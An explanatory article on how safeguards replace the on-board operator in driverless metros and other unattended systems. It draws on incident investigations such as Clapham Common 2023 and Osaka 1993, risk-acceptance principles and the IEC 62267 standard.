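# Safeguards for autonomous systems with no human operator on board

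## What an operator on board does and what must replace it

Trains, mining trucks, drones, ships and cars can now run with nobody at the controls and, in many cases, no staff aboard. Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s; most of the other machines came later. The driver, pilot or attendant on board kept people safe in several ways, only some of which involved steering. Without that person, equipment, written procedures or people elsewhere must take over the safety work. Any of that work left undone creates a risk that someone has to accept. A safeguard is any technical or procedural measure that prevents a hazard, detects it or limits its harm. The methods for choosing safeguards were developed for physical machines, but some researchers now want to use them for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions through software tools with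 little step-by-step direction.

### Smoke on a Northern line train

At about 17:43 on 5 May 2023, a Northern line train with roughly 500 people on board pulled out of Clapham Common station in London. Smoke and a burning smell had entered the train, and within seconds a passenger in the fourth car pulled the emergency alarm. The train stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel and four still at the platform, and its doors stayed shut. Over the next four and a half minutes, about 100 people got out through the doors between the cars or through broken windows, and a few reported minor injuries. There was no fire. London Underground's engineers attributed the smell, and possibly the smoke, to grinding paste and debris heating up on a brake resistor, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2024).

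A computer was already driving this train. The operator in the cab started it from each station, watched the track and dealt with anything unusual. The incident is therefore a fair guide to what a person still does when driving is automated.

Someone had to notice the smoke and judge how serious it was. The operator heard about it over the alarm's talkback link, but there was so much noise that after two or three attempts to clarify, the operator had only the impression of a burning smell and some smoke. Station staff were getting similar reports every week, and these often turned out to be what they called "brake dust". The operator assumed this was brake dust too and made no mayday call.

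Equipment determined whether the train stopped or continued. On these trains, the alarm applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is still at a platform; otherwise the train continues to the next station, where help is easier to give. The operator was responsible for calling for help and calming passengers. The operator's first call went unanswered because the controller was busy with another incident. London Underground's rule book required the operator to tell passengers what had happened, but the operator was focused on reaching control and told them nothing until the doors were opening.

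The doors were the worst problem. From the cab, the operator could not open the doors of the four cars at the platform without also opening those of the two in the tunnel. A station assistant on the platform could open each set of doors with an outside valve, and the rules allowed this in an emergency, but the assistant believed it required the station manager's permission and radioed for it repeatedly but got no answer. The operator saw on the cab monitors that passengers were climbing out of windows and, in a second call, told a signaller so at 17:46:05. This call prompted the control room to instruct the assistant, 75 seconds later, to open the doors. Until then the control room had not known what was happening, because its video link to the station had failed.

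### The operator's safety work

An operator on board is responsible for control, perception, diagnosis, improvisation, care of other people and legal responsibility. Control means starting, braking and working the doors. Automation generally takes over these tasks first because speed and distance are easy to measure.

An operator's perception includes noticing hazards that nobody thought to fit a sensor for. *Barcelona Metro Fire, 136 Injured* (Fakti.bg) reports that on 27 July 2026 the driver of a Barcelona metro train saw flames about 50 metres ahead in the tunnel and braked. The passengers then opened the doors by hand and fled along the track, using their phones for light, although the usual advice is to wait for firefighters. *Barcelona metro service resumes after fire leaves 137 passengers needing medical treatment* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that medics treated 137 people, none of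 whose lives were in danger.

Diagnosis is harder to assess. RAIB calls the Clapham Common operator's "brake dust" conclusion mistaken, but the operator was nearly right about the smoke, since staff also use that name for debris smouldering on a resistor. The operator did not recognise that frightened people had become the bigger danger. Care of others bears directly on that danger, because the crowd research RAIB cites suggests that alarm in a packed space keeps growing until someone credible explains what is happening. The operator improvised well. The control room could not see the escape, and the operator gave it its first information by using cab monitors meant for checking the platform before departure.

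Legal responsibility means that an identifiable person has the duty to act and the authority to do it, but different people can hold the duty and the authority. On 12 January 2015, a Washington metro train with about 380 passengers stopped in a smoke-filled tunnel. *L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records that the operator told the control centre he needed to return to the station. He knew what was needed but lacked permission to move the train. He asked repeatedly, and controllers told him to wait, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. train operator told to stay put in smoke-filled tunnel* (2015). One passenger died and 91 people were injured (Nunez, *NTSB*).

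Rule books cover control and formal duties in detail, but their coverage of perception is limited to a line about staying vigilant, and their coverage of diagnosis to an instruction to investigate the incident. They omit improvisation and the passing of news between people who cannot see what the driver sees. Researchers in Helsinki studied this unlisted work when the city planned to automate its metro fully in 2014. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010) drew on interviews with 12 drivers and field observations of four, all chosen by the metro organisation. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) extended the work to three linked studies. The researchers found that drivers anticipate and interpret events around the train and link the other people who run the system. They concluded that full automation could raise safety issues if nobody accounted for these roles. Interviews and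 a few observations can establish that this hidden work exists, but not how often it prevents an accident.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

Several definitions of risk, hazard and harm are in circulation, so Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards wrote a lexicon for its own use. The machinery standard ISO 12100, as quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines risk in the same words.

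In transport, a hazard can be defined as a condition that could lead to harm, such as smoke in a stopped car with locked doors. The cause is whatever produces that condition, here the debris on the resistor. An accident is the event in which harm happens, such as when a passenger climbs out of a window, stumbles across the platform and falls onto a live rail. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place.

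Nobody fell at Clapham Common, where the platform is an island 3.7 metres wide with a track on either side. A southbound train pulled in along the far edge 23 seconds after the northbound one stopped, and it blocked the drop to the track. Analysts should not count this as a safeguard, because the train arrived then by chance.

Under ISO 12100, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In an emergency, an operator mostly improves the chance of avoiding or limiting harm. A system without an operator may therefore be more dangerous when a hazardous event such as smoke occurs, even if such events are no more frequent than before.

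### Which safeguards come first

Engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they cannot, they add protective equipment, and they rely on rules, training and warnings only for the risk that remains. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, describes an iterative process in which designers reassess the risk after each change until what remains is tolerable. For the smoking resistor, a brake with no grid for debris to settle on would remove the source of the smoke. A smoke detector, or doors that the operator could open car by car, would be protective equipment, and the duty to make an announcement is a rule.

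The ranking reflects how the measures fail. Equipment, a technical safeguard, works whether or not anybody remembers it, provided someone maintains it. Engineers can also give it an integrity level, which states how dependable it must be. Rules are procedural safeguards, so they depend on a person who has learned them, recalls them under stress and has time to carry them out, and they can lapse without anyone noticing.

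In August 2013, passengers on a Central line train at Holland Park smelled burning, and around 13 climbed out between the cars before staff opened the doors. London Underground built a training scenario from the incident. In 2016 it cut annual refresher training for train operators from four days to one and dropped the scenario. The operator at Clapham Common, who trained in 2019, had never heard of the Holland Park incident. The course material for new operators also left out the rule book's step of telling passengers what had happened.

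Washington's Metrorail had a procedure for stopping all trains at the first report of smoke. If staff had followed it, the train at L'Enfant Plaza would not have been in the smoke, according to the investigators' findings in Progressive Railroading. Metrorail added instructions for station evacuations to its rule book after another smoke incident in March 2025, according to *Evacuation for Life Safety Reasons* (2026) from WMSC, the commission that oversees Metrorail's safety. Rules are cheap and quick to issue, which is probably why so many investigations end with a new one.

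A technical safeguard against one hazard can worsen another, so a designer who adds one has to check its effect on the other hazards. For example, locked doors keep passengers from falling into a tunnel, but at Clapham Common they also kept passengers in the smoke.

Removing the operator leaves no one on board to carry out the rules written for that role. The designer can build each rule into equipment or assign it to the control centre. The second option works only if someone at the centre is free to answer. On 5 May 2023, the controller was not free to do so.

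### Finding the hazards

Analysts rely mainly on three long-established methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes the parts of a system one at a time, lists the ways each can fail and traces the consequences forward. For a brake resistor, the list might include a stopped fan and a build-up of debris, and the debris leads to smoke in the car above. FMEA covers broken parts thoroughly but is much weaker at finding hazards that arise when everything works as designed. After the Clapham Common incident, for example, London Underground tested the train's alarm and public address systems and found both in working order.

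To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as passengers breaking out of a stopped train, and works backward to the combination of conditions that would cause it. Suppose a breakout requires smoke, shut doors and silence from the staff. In this example, with invented figures, smoke is present in 1 emergency stop in 10, the doors stay shut in 1 in 5, and staff say nothing in 1 in 10. If the three conditions are independent, the analyst multiplies these rates and gets a breakout in 1 stop in 500.

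The assumption that the safeguards fail independently is weak. At Clapham Common, the operator was waiting to hear from control before dealing with the doors, and was too busy trying to reach control to speak to the passengers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables several safeguards at once. If passengers hear nothing only when the doors are also shut, the figure becomes 1 in 100, five times worse.

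A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a guided group review in which people who know the system apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "late" or "part of", to each of its intended functions. For the function "tell the passengers what has happened", "late" describes the failure at Clapham Common. "Part of" would lead the group to ask whether speaking to one car is enough, since the talkback link reaches only one. London Underground's trainers had already noticed that the rule did not make this clear. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers hazards from control actions and interactions as well as from broken parts.

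All of these depend on what the analysts can imagine or remember. London Underground's customer risk assessment for Clapham Common did not include passengers forcing their way out of a train at the platform, although passengers had done so at Holland Park a decade earlier.

### Grades of automation

How much of the operator's work needs a substitute depends on how much is already automated. IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the international safety standard for driverless and unattended metros, defines five grades of automation (GoA) by how work is divided between the operator and the automated system.

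| Grade | Name | Technical system takes over | Staff keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | On-sight | Control of points only | Everything else |
| GoA1 | Non-automated | Safe route, distance between trains, part of speed supervision | Driving, track, doors, emergencies |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated | Speed, acceleration and braking | Track, doors, safe departure, emergencies |
| GoA3 | Driverless | Preventing collisions with obstacles and people; sometimes doors and departure | Putting trains in and out of service, train status, emergencies |
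| GoA4 | Unattended | All of the above, including doors and train status | Emergencies, alone or together with technical systems, from the control centre |

The train at Clapham Common was effectively running at GoA2. Handling emergencies is the last task to move off the train, and even at GoA4 the standard allows control-centre staff to do it, with or without technical systems. In *Automation in Railway*, Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe the remote train operator as a new role at GoA3 and GoA4.

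Cars have a separate scale, SAE J3016, which runs from level 0 (no driving automation) to level 5. At level 3, a person must take over on request. At levels 4 and 5, the car must reach a safe condition by itself.

### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

No set of safeguards brings the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide when to stop adding them. IEC leaves that decision to the railway authority in agreement with the safety regulator, and notes that principles for accepting risk differ between countries.

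British practice is to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Whoever runs the system must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. The French principle, GAMAB (or GAME, a close variant), requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. A city can therefore accept more risk from smoke on driverless trains in exchange for less risk from drivers' mistakes. Under a fixed ceiling, a regulator sets a maximum chance of death per person per year, regardless of cost or how safe existing systems are.

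A hypothetical metro shows how much these can differ. Its old line, which has drivers, carries 100,000 regular passengers and has 0.4 expected deaths a year. The regulator allows at most 1 death per 100,000 passengers a year, which is 1 death a year for this line. The city values preventing one death at €3 million and plans over 30 years.

Design A keeps the old stations and has 0.5 expected deaths a year. The only safeguard it could still add is platform screens, which would cost €180 million and prevent 0.2 deaths a year, or six over the period. That is €30 million per death prevented, ten times the city's figure. Design B already has screens but no smoke detectors in its cars, and it has 0.3 expected deaths a year. Detectors would cost €6 million and prevent 0.1 deaths a year, or three over the period, which is €2 million per death prevented.

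| Design | Expected deaths a year | Fixed ceiling | GAMAB | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B | 0.3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Both designs meet the limit on risk. GAMAB accepts only B, and ALARP accepts only A, the more dangerous design. ALARP rejects B because the builder has left out a reasonably practicable safety measure, the detectors. Once the city fits them, B passes every test. Regulators can also combine the principles. British practice, for example, sets an upper limit on risk in addition to the ALARP test.

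An ALARP calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of deaths. London Underground's quantified risk model included passengers escaping from trains only after a confirmed fire, which is rare. It left out suspected fires, and RAIB concluded that it underestimated how often people escape and therefore the risk. Staff who worked on the model had not foreseen that an escape at a platform could kill anyone. An ALARP calculation with these omissions would undervalue the safeguards that the passengers at Clapham Common lacked.

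Passengers also don't judge by expected deaths alone. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a European survey of 519 people in which acceptance was strong for GoA2 and GoA3 but significantly lower for GoA4, partly because of the absence of staff. The same concern arose publicly in Paris in September 2019, after a driverless train ran past several stations without stopping. The operating company said that the train had stopped in accordance with safety procedures and that nobody had been in danger, while a union said that passengers had been helpless without an employee on board (The Local, *Paris Metro passengers get 'fright of their life' on runaway driverless train*, 2019). The union already opposed automation, so it was not a neutral party. But both accounts could be true, because the company was talking about control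 of the train and the union was talking mostly about the people inside it.

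## Driverless trains before a common standard, 1981 to 2005

Trains could run without drivers decades before cars could, mostly because driving a train involves few decisions. The track guides the train, so the system only has to control its speed and where it stops. Builders can also fence off the track or raise it on a viaduct, which keeps out most of the hazards a car driver has to watch for. Railways also already had signalling that stopped trains if it failed. Stopping is nearly always safe for a train, unlike for an aircraft in flight. An important exception is a train full of people in a smoky tunnel.

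There were commercial reasons too. *新交通システムへの"ALSUS"複合剛体トロリの適用* (1981), an article about power rails in Hitachi's technical journal, describes a new kind of transit meant to relieve congestion, traffic noise and the poor finances of city transport. Rubber-tyred trains would run on their own track and carry more people than buses but fewer than a metro. Small trains have to run often to carry a useful number of people, and a driver costs as much on a small train as on a large one, so a large part of the appeal was computer control that allowed a crew of one or none.

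### How train protection fails towards "stop"

Engineers call equipment fail-safe if its foreseeable faults leave the system in a safe condition. Conventional train protection does this in five steps:

1. Engineers divide the line into sections called blocks and run a weak current through the rails of each one. The current holds up a relay, an electrically operated switch. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the block counts as occupied. A cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect.
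2. Before a train can enter a junction, the interlocking, which links points and signals, locks the points in position and blocks every conflicting route.
3. Trackside equipment sends the train a speed limit for its block, and the limit falls to zero behind the train ahead. If the transmission fails, the train brakes as it would for a limit of zero.
4. Equipment on the train compares the actual speed with the limit and applies the emergency brake if the train is going too fast.
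5. Air pressure or an electric current holds the emergency brake off, so a burst pipe or a loss of power puts it on.

Rubber tyres do not connect the rails electrically, so lines that use them need other detectors for the first step.

The space to leave behind each train depends on the stopping distance of the train following it, d = vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. A train travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a two-second delay and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, covers 30 metres before braking and 112.5 while braking, or about 143 metres in all. If poor grip halves the deceleration, the total rises to 255 metres. Designers therefore have to assume the worst braking they expect in service, and a train that brakes less well than that may not stop in the space left.

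The system that drives the train is separate from the one that protects it. On Yokohama's driverless line, automatic train operation (ATO) runs the train and sets its speed, while automatic train control (ATC) works the brakes, according to SoraNews24's *Driverless train reverses by accident in Japan injuring over a dozen passengers* (2019). This division lets engineers concentrate on the part that stops the train. As long as the ATC works, a fault in the ATO should cause a delay or a rough ride at worst. London's Victoria line had combined automatic driving with automatic protection since 1968, but with an operator in the cab.

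Train protection and automatic driving together cover only four of the 12 basic functions behind the IEC's grades of automation. The operator handled the other eight, and signalling is little help with them. For example, a person on the track does not connect the rails as a train's wheels and axles do, so the block still counts as empty.

### Replacing the driver's eyes

Kobe's Port Liner opened in February 1981, and Lille's VAL, a small rubber-tyred metro, followed in 1983. Both lines have a wall along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. Nobody has to watch for passengers falling in front of a train, because passengers cannot easily reach the track.

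London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with open platforms and a member of staff on every train. That person works the doors and checks that the train can leave safely, but usually does not watch the track ahead, which fences and viaducts are supposed to keep clear. Lyon's line D has run without drivers since 1992, with neither platform doors nor on-board staff. Infrared beams in the stations detect anyone who falls onto the track, and the system stops the trains.

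Doors are better than detection at preventing injuries, since detection responds only after someone has fallen. Suppose a passenger falls 100 metres in front of the train in the earlier example and a sensor detects the fall at once. The train covers 30 metres before the brakes take hold and brakes over the other 70, so it reaches the passenger at about 33 km/h, and a train with a driver would be going at least that fast.

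Platform doors are expensive, and trains have to stop in line with them. Passengers can also get trapped between the doors and the train. Detection works with existing platforms and different types of train. Its main drawback is false alarms. Litter on the track can stop the service, and control staff who see many false alarms may start to discount them, much as staff at Clapham Common did with reports of "brake dust". Neither doors nor detection protects the track between stations, where both kinds of line rely on keeping people out.

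An attendant on board can smell smoke, open a door by hand and talk to frightened passengers, but only on one train. Control-centre staff can look after a whole line through cameras and intercoms, which costs much less, but they may be busy or cut off in an emergency, as they were at Clapham Common. They can also miss problems. When a Yokohama train set off in the wrong direction in 2019, three people were monitoring it, and SoraNews24 reports that none of them noticed until the emergency stop.

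Tokyo Metro has automatic driving on its Marunouchi and Namboku lines but keeps a driver on every train to respond to emergencies, according to grape Japan. This is reasonable for long, crowded trains in tunnels, but the case for a driver is weaker on a short viaduct line, where help can reach a stopped train more easily.

### The Osaka accident of October 1993

Osaka's New Tram opened in March 1981 and ran with staff aboard for its first decade. It began running fully unattended on 20 October 1991, according to Japan Trains Live, an anonymous reference site.

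On 5 October 1993, less than two years later, a train failed to stop at its terminus, Suminoekoen, and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The accident injured more than 200 passengers, according to Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers*. It also interrupted unattended running on the line.

The usual explanation is that a faulty relay kept the braking command from reaching the brakes. If so, the fault was in the last step of the chain, and the train could have failed to brake even if detection, speed limits and supervision all worked perfectly. It would also mean that the circuit was not fail-safe, because a fail-safe circuit applies the brakes when a relay dies instead of needing a live signal to start braking.

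On open track, a train that brakes late may still have empty blocks ahead of it, but at a terminus it has only the short distance to the buffer.

An attendant might not have had time to prevent the crash. In an invented example, a train approaches at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), needs 50 metres to stop, and should stop 20 metres short of the buffer. It covers the spare 20 metres in two seconds, so an attendant would have only that long after the missed braking point to notice the problem and get the brakes on. A driver who is already braking for the platform might manage that, but an attendant who is watching the passengers probably would not. The attendant would also need a brake control that did not pass through the failed component. The example suggests that putting staff back on the train is a weak safeguard against this hazard. A separate route to the emergency brake would be much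 better.

### Different rules for the same hazard

Each country fitted driverless trains into its existing law. Germany applied BOStrab, the federal ordinance on building and operating tramways, which also covers metros. Operators must follow its provisions, the supervisory authority's orders and generally accepted engineering practice, but they can depart from particular provisions if they prove that the alternative is at least as safe. A city can therefore argue for detection instead of platform doors, as Nuremberg did in the 2000s when it planned a driverless line with open platforms and radar to monitor the track.

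French practice follows the GAMAB principle, which applies to the safety of a system as a whole and does not specify how to protect the platform edge. Lille chose doors while Lyon chose beams, so national rules cannot fully explain the choice. Budgets, station layouts and the supplier's existing product probably mattered as much.

Japan regulates railways through ministerial ordinances, called *shorei*, and its driverless lines generally have closed platforms. In July 1983 it also set a basic specification to standardise the new transit systems and chose Yokohama's planned line as the first to use it, according to the City of Yokohama's chronology of the project, *新交通システム金沢シーサイドライン計画の歩み* (2019). The line opened in 1989.

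Lines with similar equipment were not equally safe, because the shared specification could leave out a serious fault. After the 2019 accident in Yokohama, which investigators traced to a broken wire, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) convened a panel that included the other operators of driverless lines. The panel confirmed that the other operators' trains would not run at all if such a wire broke (MLIT, *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ*, 2019). Engineers elsewhere had already dealt with the hazard, but their solution had apparently not reached Yokohama.

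Engineers in Germany decided how much risk to accept using a fixed ceiling called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). The ceiling is based on the lowest natural death rate in any age group, about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. A supplier that had proved its trains safe by comparison with an existing French metro would need a different argument for a German authority, even for identical trains.

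### The provisional specification of 2005

By the early 2000s, cities had more than 20 years of experience with driverless lines, but an authority approving its first one had no international list of hazards to check the design against. It could copy another city's safeguards without knowing which hazards they addressed, or do its own analysis from scratch. Copying risked missing a hazard that the other city handled through a local rule, and a new analysis would cover only the hazards its analysts thought of.

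In December 2005, IEC published IEC/PAS 62267 to fill this gap. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a type of document that IEC releases before it meets the requirements for a full standard. The specification covers the safety requirements "needed to compensate for the absence of the driver or attendant staff". It uses generic hazard analysis, in which experts list the hazards once for a whole class of systems and each project adapts the list to its own case.

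The specification requires every project to consider a minimum set of foreseeable hazards and describes solutions that have worked elsewhere, but it does not prescribe equipment. A project can add no safeguard against a listed hazard if the transport authority and the regulator already consider the risk tolerable. Lille and Lyon could both have followed the specification without changing their platforms. Countries with such different rules probably could not have agreed on any other kind of document, but two lines that follow it may not be equally safe.

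The specification applies only to city trains on their own track, separate from road traffic and pedestrians. It excludes main-line railways, cable-driven systems and most airport shuttles. It also excludes driverless lines designed before it took effect, including all of those described above. When a city converts an existing metro, the specification doesn't cover risks that the old system already had, so a platform as narrow as the one at Clapham Common could remain without the specification requiring anyone to reconsider it.

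The IEC warned in a note that the text was incomplete and reflected the working group's position in June 2005. The table of top-level hazards, the core of the method, was labelled "under consideration". The experts had also not decided who should be responsible for closing the doors on a driverless train with staff aboard.

Some hazards also received more attention than others. The requirements for passengers on platforms take up about four pages, while those for passengers inside trains take up about one. One entry in the list of 12 basic functions combines train diagnostics, the detection of fire, smoke and derailment, and the handling of emergency calls and evacuations. That entry covers most of what the operator at Clapham Common had to deal with.

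The specification was valid for three years and could be extended once, for three more. The IEC text also appeared in identical Dutch and British versions. A full standard replaced the specification in 2009.

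## The metro standard that lists safeguards for a missing driver

IEC published the full standard, IEC 62267, in July 2009. It covers only the requirements that make up for a missing driver or attendant on an exclusive guideway, a track that no other kind of transport uses (IEC, 2009). It doesn't cover hazards such as a weak viaduct or a badly designed brake, because these would be just as dangerous with a driver in the cab.

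In March 2011 IEC added a 22-page companion, IEC/TR 62267-2, containing the hazard analysis its experts did to write the standard. The analysis traces each hazard to its causes and lists safeguards that might make up for the absent staff. The standard itself contains the detailed requirements for those safeguards. IEC says both documents draw on experience of designing and running driverless lines in North America, Europe and Asia.

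### What the standard leaves out

Most of the standard's limits on scope are the same as in the 2005 specification, including the exclusion of main-line railways and of driverless lines that already existed. The standard also doesn't cover vehicles that follow magnetic or optical markers instead of rails, or the risks of building or dismantling a line. A transport authority can still require the standard for an excluded type of system, such as an airport shuttle.

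The standard includes requirements for level crossings, so an exclusive guideway can apparently have a road across it. This is hard to reconcile with IEC's definition, which rules out interference from other types of transport.

The standard does not cover security separately. IEC notes that some of the safety requirements may also help with security, and the standard includes rules for foreseeable vandalism and requires video cameras in trains. These measures help against a passenger who jams a door or starts a fire, but they are little help against someone who breaks into the control system and switches off the smoke detectors. An analyst can estimate how often detectors fail by accident, but an attacker can choose when to strike and disable several safeguards at once.

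### From a function to a safeguard

The analysis starts from the driver's work and not from the equipment. IEC took the 12 basic functions behind the grades of automation and considered the hazards that belong to each. It then followed every hazard through the same chain. The gap between a train and a curved platform can illustrate the steps:

1. Train function: preventing injuries between the platform and the train.
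2. Hazard: a wide gap at the train door.
3. Cause: the platform is curved and the cars are straight.
4. Trigger: a child steps short while boarding.
5. Hazardous situation: the child's leg is in the gap and the train is about to leave.
6. Accident: the train starts and crushes the leg.
7. Possible safeguards: something that narrows the gap, equipment that holds the train still during boarding, or staff who watch the doors.

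Separating the steps helps a designer see where a safeguard could act. A straight platform would remove the cause. Holding the train still can keep a stumble from becoming a serious injury, though the gap remains. Watching the doors works only if somebody is looking at the right door at the right time.

The 12 functions fall into six groups. Clause 7 of the standard lists hazardous situations and possible safeguards in eight tables, one for each function that staff still perform on a GoA2 train.

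| Function group | Functions | Tables in clause 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring safe movement of trains | Safe route, distance between trains, safe speed | None |
| Driving | Acceleration and braking | None |
| Supervising the guideway | Preventing collisions with obstacles and with people | 2 |
| Supervising passenger transfer | Doors, injuries between cars or between platform and train, safe starting | 3 |
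| Operating a train | Putting trains in and out of service, supervising their status | 2 |
| Detecting and managing emergencies | Diagnostics, fire, smoke, derailment, emergency calls, evacuation | 1 |

The two groups without tables cover work that equipment already does on a GoA2 train, so removing the driver leaves none of that work undone. The companion analysis includes hazards from all six groups.

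Clause 8 sets minimum requirements for each safeguard, which apply only if a project uses that safeguard. A city that builds open platforms with detection can ignore the requirements for platform doors, but its detectors should meet the requirements for detection. A project can depart from even these minimums if its own risk analysis shows that local conditions call for something different. The clause has separate parts for platforms, trains, boarding areas, the track and depots, so one safeguard can address several hazards without IEC repeating its requirements.

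The standard also fills some gaps in the 2005 specification, which had only about one page on passengers inside trains. IEC's table of contents lists 17 headings on safeguards in trains under Clause 8, including smoke detection, emergency exits and public address. IEC also settled that either the staff or the equipment may close the doors when a driverless train has staff aboard.

The IEC list is meant to protect staff, outside emergency services, the public and property as well as passengers. A firefighter who walks into a tunnel depends, just as a passenger does, on somebody having stopped the trains and switched off the power.

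### A person on the track

The function here is to prevent collisions with people. The hazard is a person inside the guideway clearance, the space around the track where a moving train could hit someone. Suppose a passenger climbs down to fetch a dropped phone (the cause) and a train approaches (the trigger). The passenger is then in the path of a train that is too close to stop in time (the hazardous situation), and the train hits the passenger (the accident).

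Clause 8 has requirements for all the safeguards in the next table.

| Safeguard | Type | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed platform | Technical | Keeps passengers away from the track | Platform ends, and the space between the doors and the train |
| Open platform with detection | Technical | Stops trains once a person is on the track | A train already too close to stop |
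| Platform end door with controlled access | Technical | Lets staff into the tunnel and keeps passengers out | A door that someone forces or leaves open |
| Intrusion detection between the platform track and the line beyond | Technical | Detects a person walking off into the tunnel | People who get in elsewhere |
| Intrusion detection along the guideway | Technical | Detects people who get in between stations | False alarms, and trains that are too close |
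| Rules for passenger behaviour | Procedural | Forbid passengers to enter the track | People who fall, or who ignore the rule |
| Monitoring by control-centre staff | Procedural | Lets staff stop trains if they see somebody | Staff who are busy or looking at another camera |

Enclosed platforms stop the chain of events at its cause, and detection does so later. A platform uses one or the other, and the remaining safeguards can supplement either.

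The detector at the end of the platform shows whether a person on the track has gone into the tunnel instead of climbing back up. If sensors cover only the platform track, a person can walk out of their range and into the tunnel, and the system might then treat the track as clear and let the trains start again.

The standard has separate requirements for the space between the platform doors and the train, where passengers can get trapped. China's Ministry of Transport requires tests of the gap protection before a fully automatic line opens, and limits how often the gap detectors may fail or activate falsely. Installing platform doors therefore creates the need for a second safeguard, which can also fail.

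None of the platform equipment protects a repair crew working between stations. The crew is supposed to be on the track, so the detectors would have to ignore them or stop the service. The standard has a separate heading for work zones.

### A fire on a train

Fire belongs to the last function group, detecting and managing emergencies. In this example, a faulty battery in somebody's luggage (the cause) sets fire to material in a passenger car (the hazard). The train stops between stations (the trigger), and people cannot leave the smoke-filled car (the hazardous situation). Passengers breathe the smoke or injure themselves escaping (the accident).

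| Safeguard | Type | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke detection on the train | Technical | Raises an alarm without waiting for a passenger | A response from staff or an automatic system |
| Emergency call device | Technical | Connects a passenger to staff | Someone free to answer |
| Video and public address | Technical | Let staff see the car and speak to passengers | A working link, and staff who use it |
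| Emergency exits and door release | Technical | Let passengers out | Safe conditions outside the train |
| Control-centre monitoring and action | Procedural | Decides where the train goes and which other trains stop | Good information and enough staff |
| Rules for a fire emergency | Procedural | Set out the response in advance | Staff who know them |
| Rules for the rescue of passengers | Procedural | Assign the work of getting people out | People who can reach the train |

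Most of the technical safeguards in this table give somebody information or a means of acting on it. An emergency call is useless if nobody answers. A platform wall is an exception because it works without anyone watching it. A project could automate part of the human response, for example by programming trains to continue to the next station after a smoke alarm, but somebody would still have to find out whether the smoke is real and get the passengers off.

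Continuing to the next station is usually better because the train covers the distance much faster than passengers can on foot. A train 900 metres from the station and travelling at 15 metres per second gets there in about a minute, plus some time for braking. If it stops where it is, passengers walking through the tunnel in a crowd at half a metre per second need 30 minutes. But a fire can cut the power or the brake line and force the train to stop, so the rules also have to cover a train that cannot move.

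Opening the doors in the tunnel ends one hazardous situation but creates another, because several hundred people may now be on the track. Intrusion detection that stops every nearby train would protect them, but might also hold a second train in the smoke. An analyst has to consider the fire row and the person-on-the-track row together to see this conflict, which is easy to forget when each function has its own table. STPA, which covers interactions between control actions, suits this kind of problem better.

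### Leaving the choice to the city and its regulator

IEC kept the 2005 specification's approach of listing safeguards without choosing among them. The companion analysis does not establish whether any safeguard or combination of safeguards is necessary, or what level of residual risk is acceptable. The transport authority and the safety regulator decide both through a specific risk analysis under IEC 62278, the general railway standard for reliability and safety.

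IEC 62278 divides the life of a system into phases, from the first concept to final disposal. According to IEC, the generic analysis helps with the risk analysis phase and with the phase that sets the resulting system requirements. The project team first defines its line, including the tunnels, platforms, climate and passengers. It then goes through the generic hazards, adds any that its design or location creates, and chooses safeguards until the authority accepts the remaining risk.

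The search for extra hazards is essential because IEC did not try to include every hazardous situation from every driverless line in the world. It wrote that doing so would not necessarily have been helpful. A longer list would be harder to use and would contain many hazards that applied to only one line. Each project therefore has to find any hazard peculiar to its own design, like the wiring fault behind the Yokohama accident of 2019.

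There is a good case for leaving the choice of safeguards open. A detector that works well on a viaduct may give constant false alarms in a dusty tunnel, and a city with narrow old platforms may have no room for platform doors. Laws and attitudes to risk also differ. *State of the art on Safety Responsibilities and Certification* (Benard, Furlan and colleagues, 2010) describes separate approval processes for nine European countries. A standard that required platform doors would have ruled out new lines like Nuremberg's, which a German authority could accept after its own analysis.

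The work by Benard and colleagues was part of MODSafe, an EU-funded project that ran from 2008 to 2012 and tried to make European practice more consistent. Its 22 partners included the operators of the London, Paris, Madrid and Barcelona metros. They produced a shared hazard and risk analysis and worked on allocating integrity levels to safety functions. But the project's *Final Report Summary*, published on the EU's research database CORDIS, says the effort to reach consensus also showed the limits of standardising technical safety functions. The partners had good reason to present the project as a success, so this admission deserves some weight.

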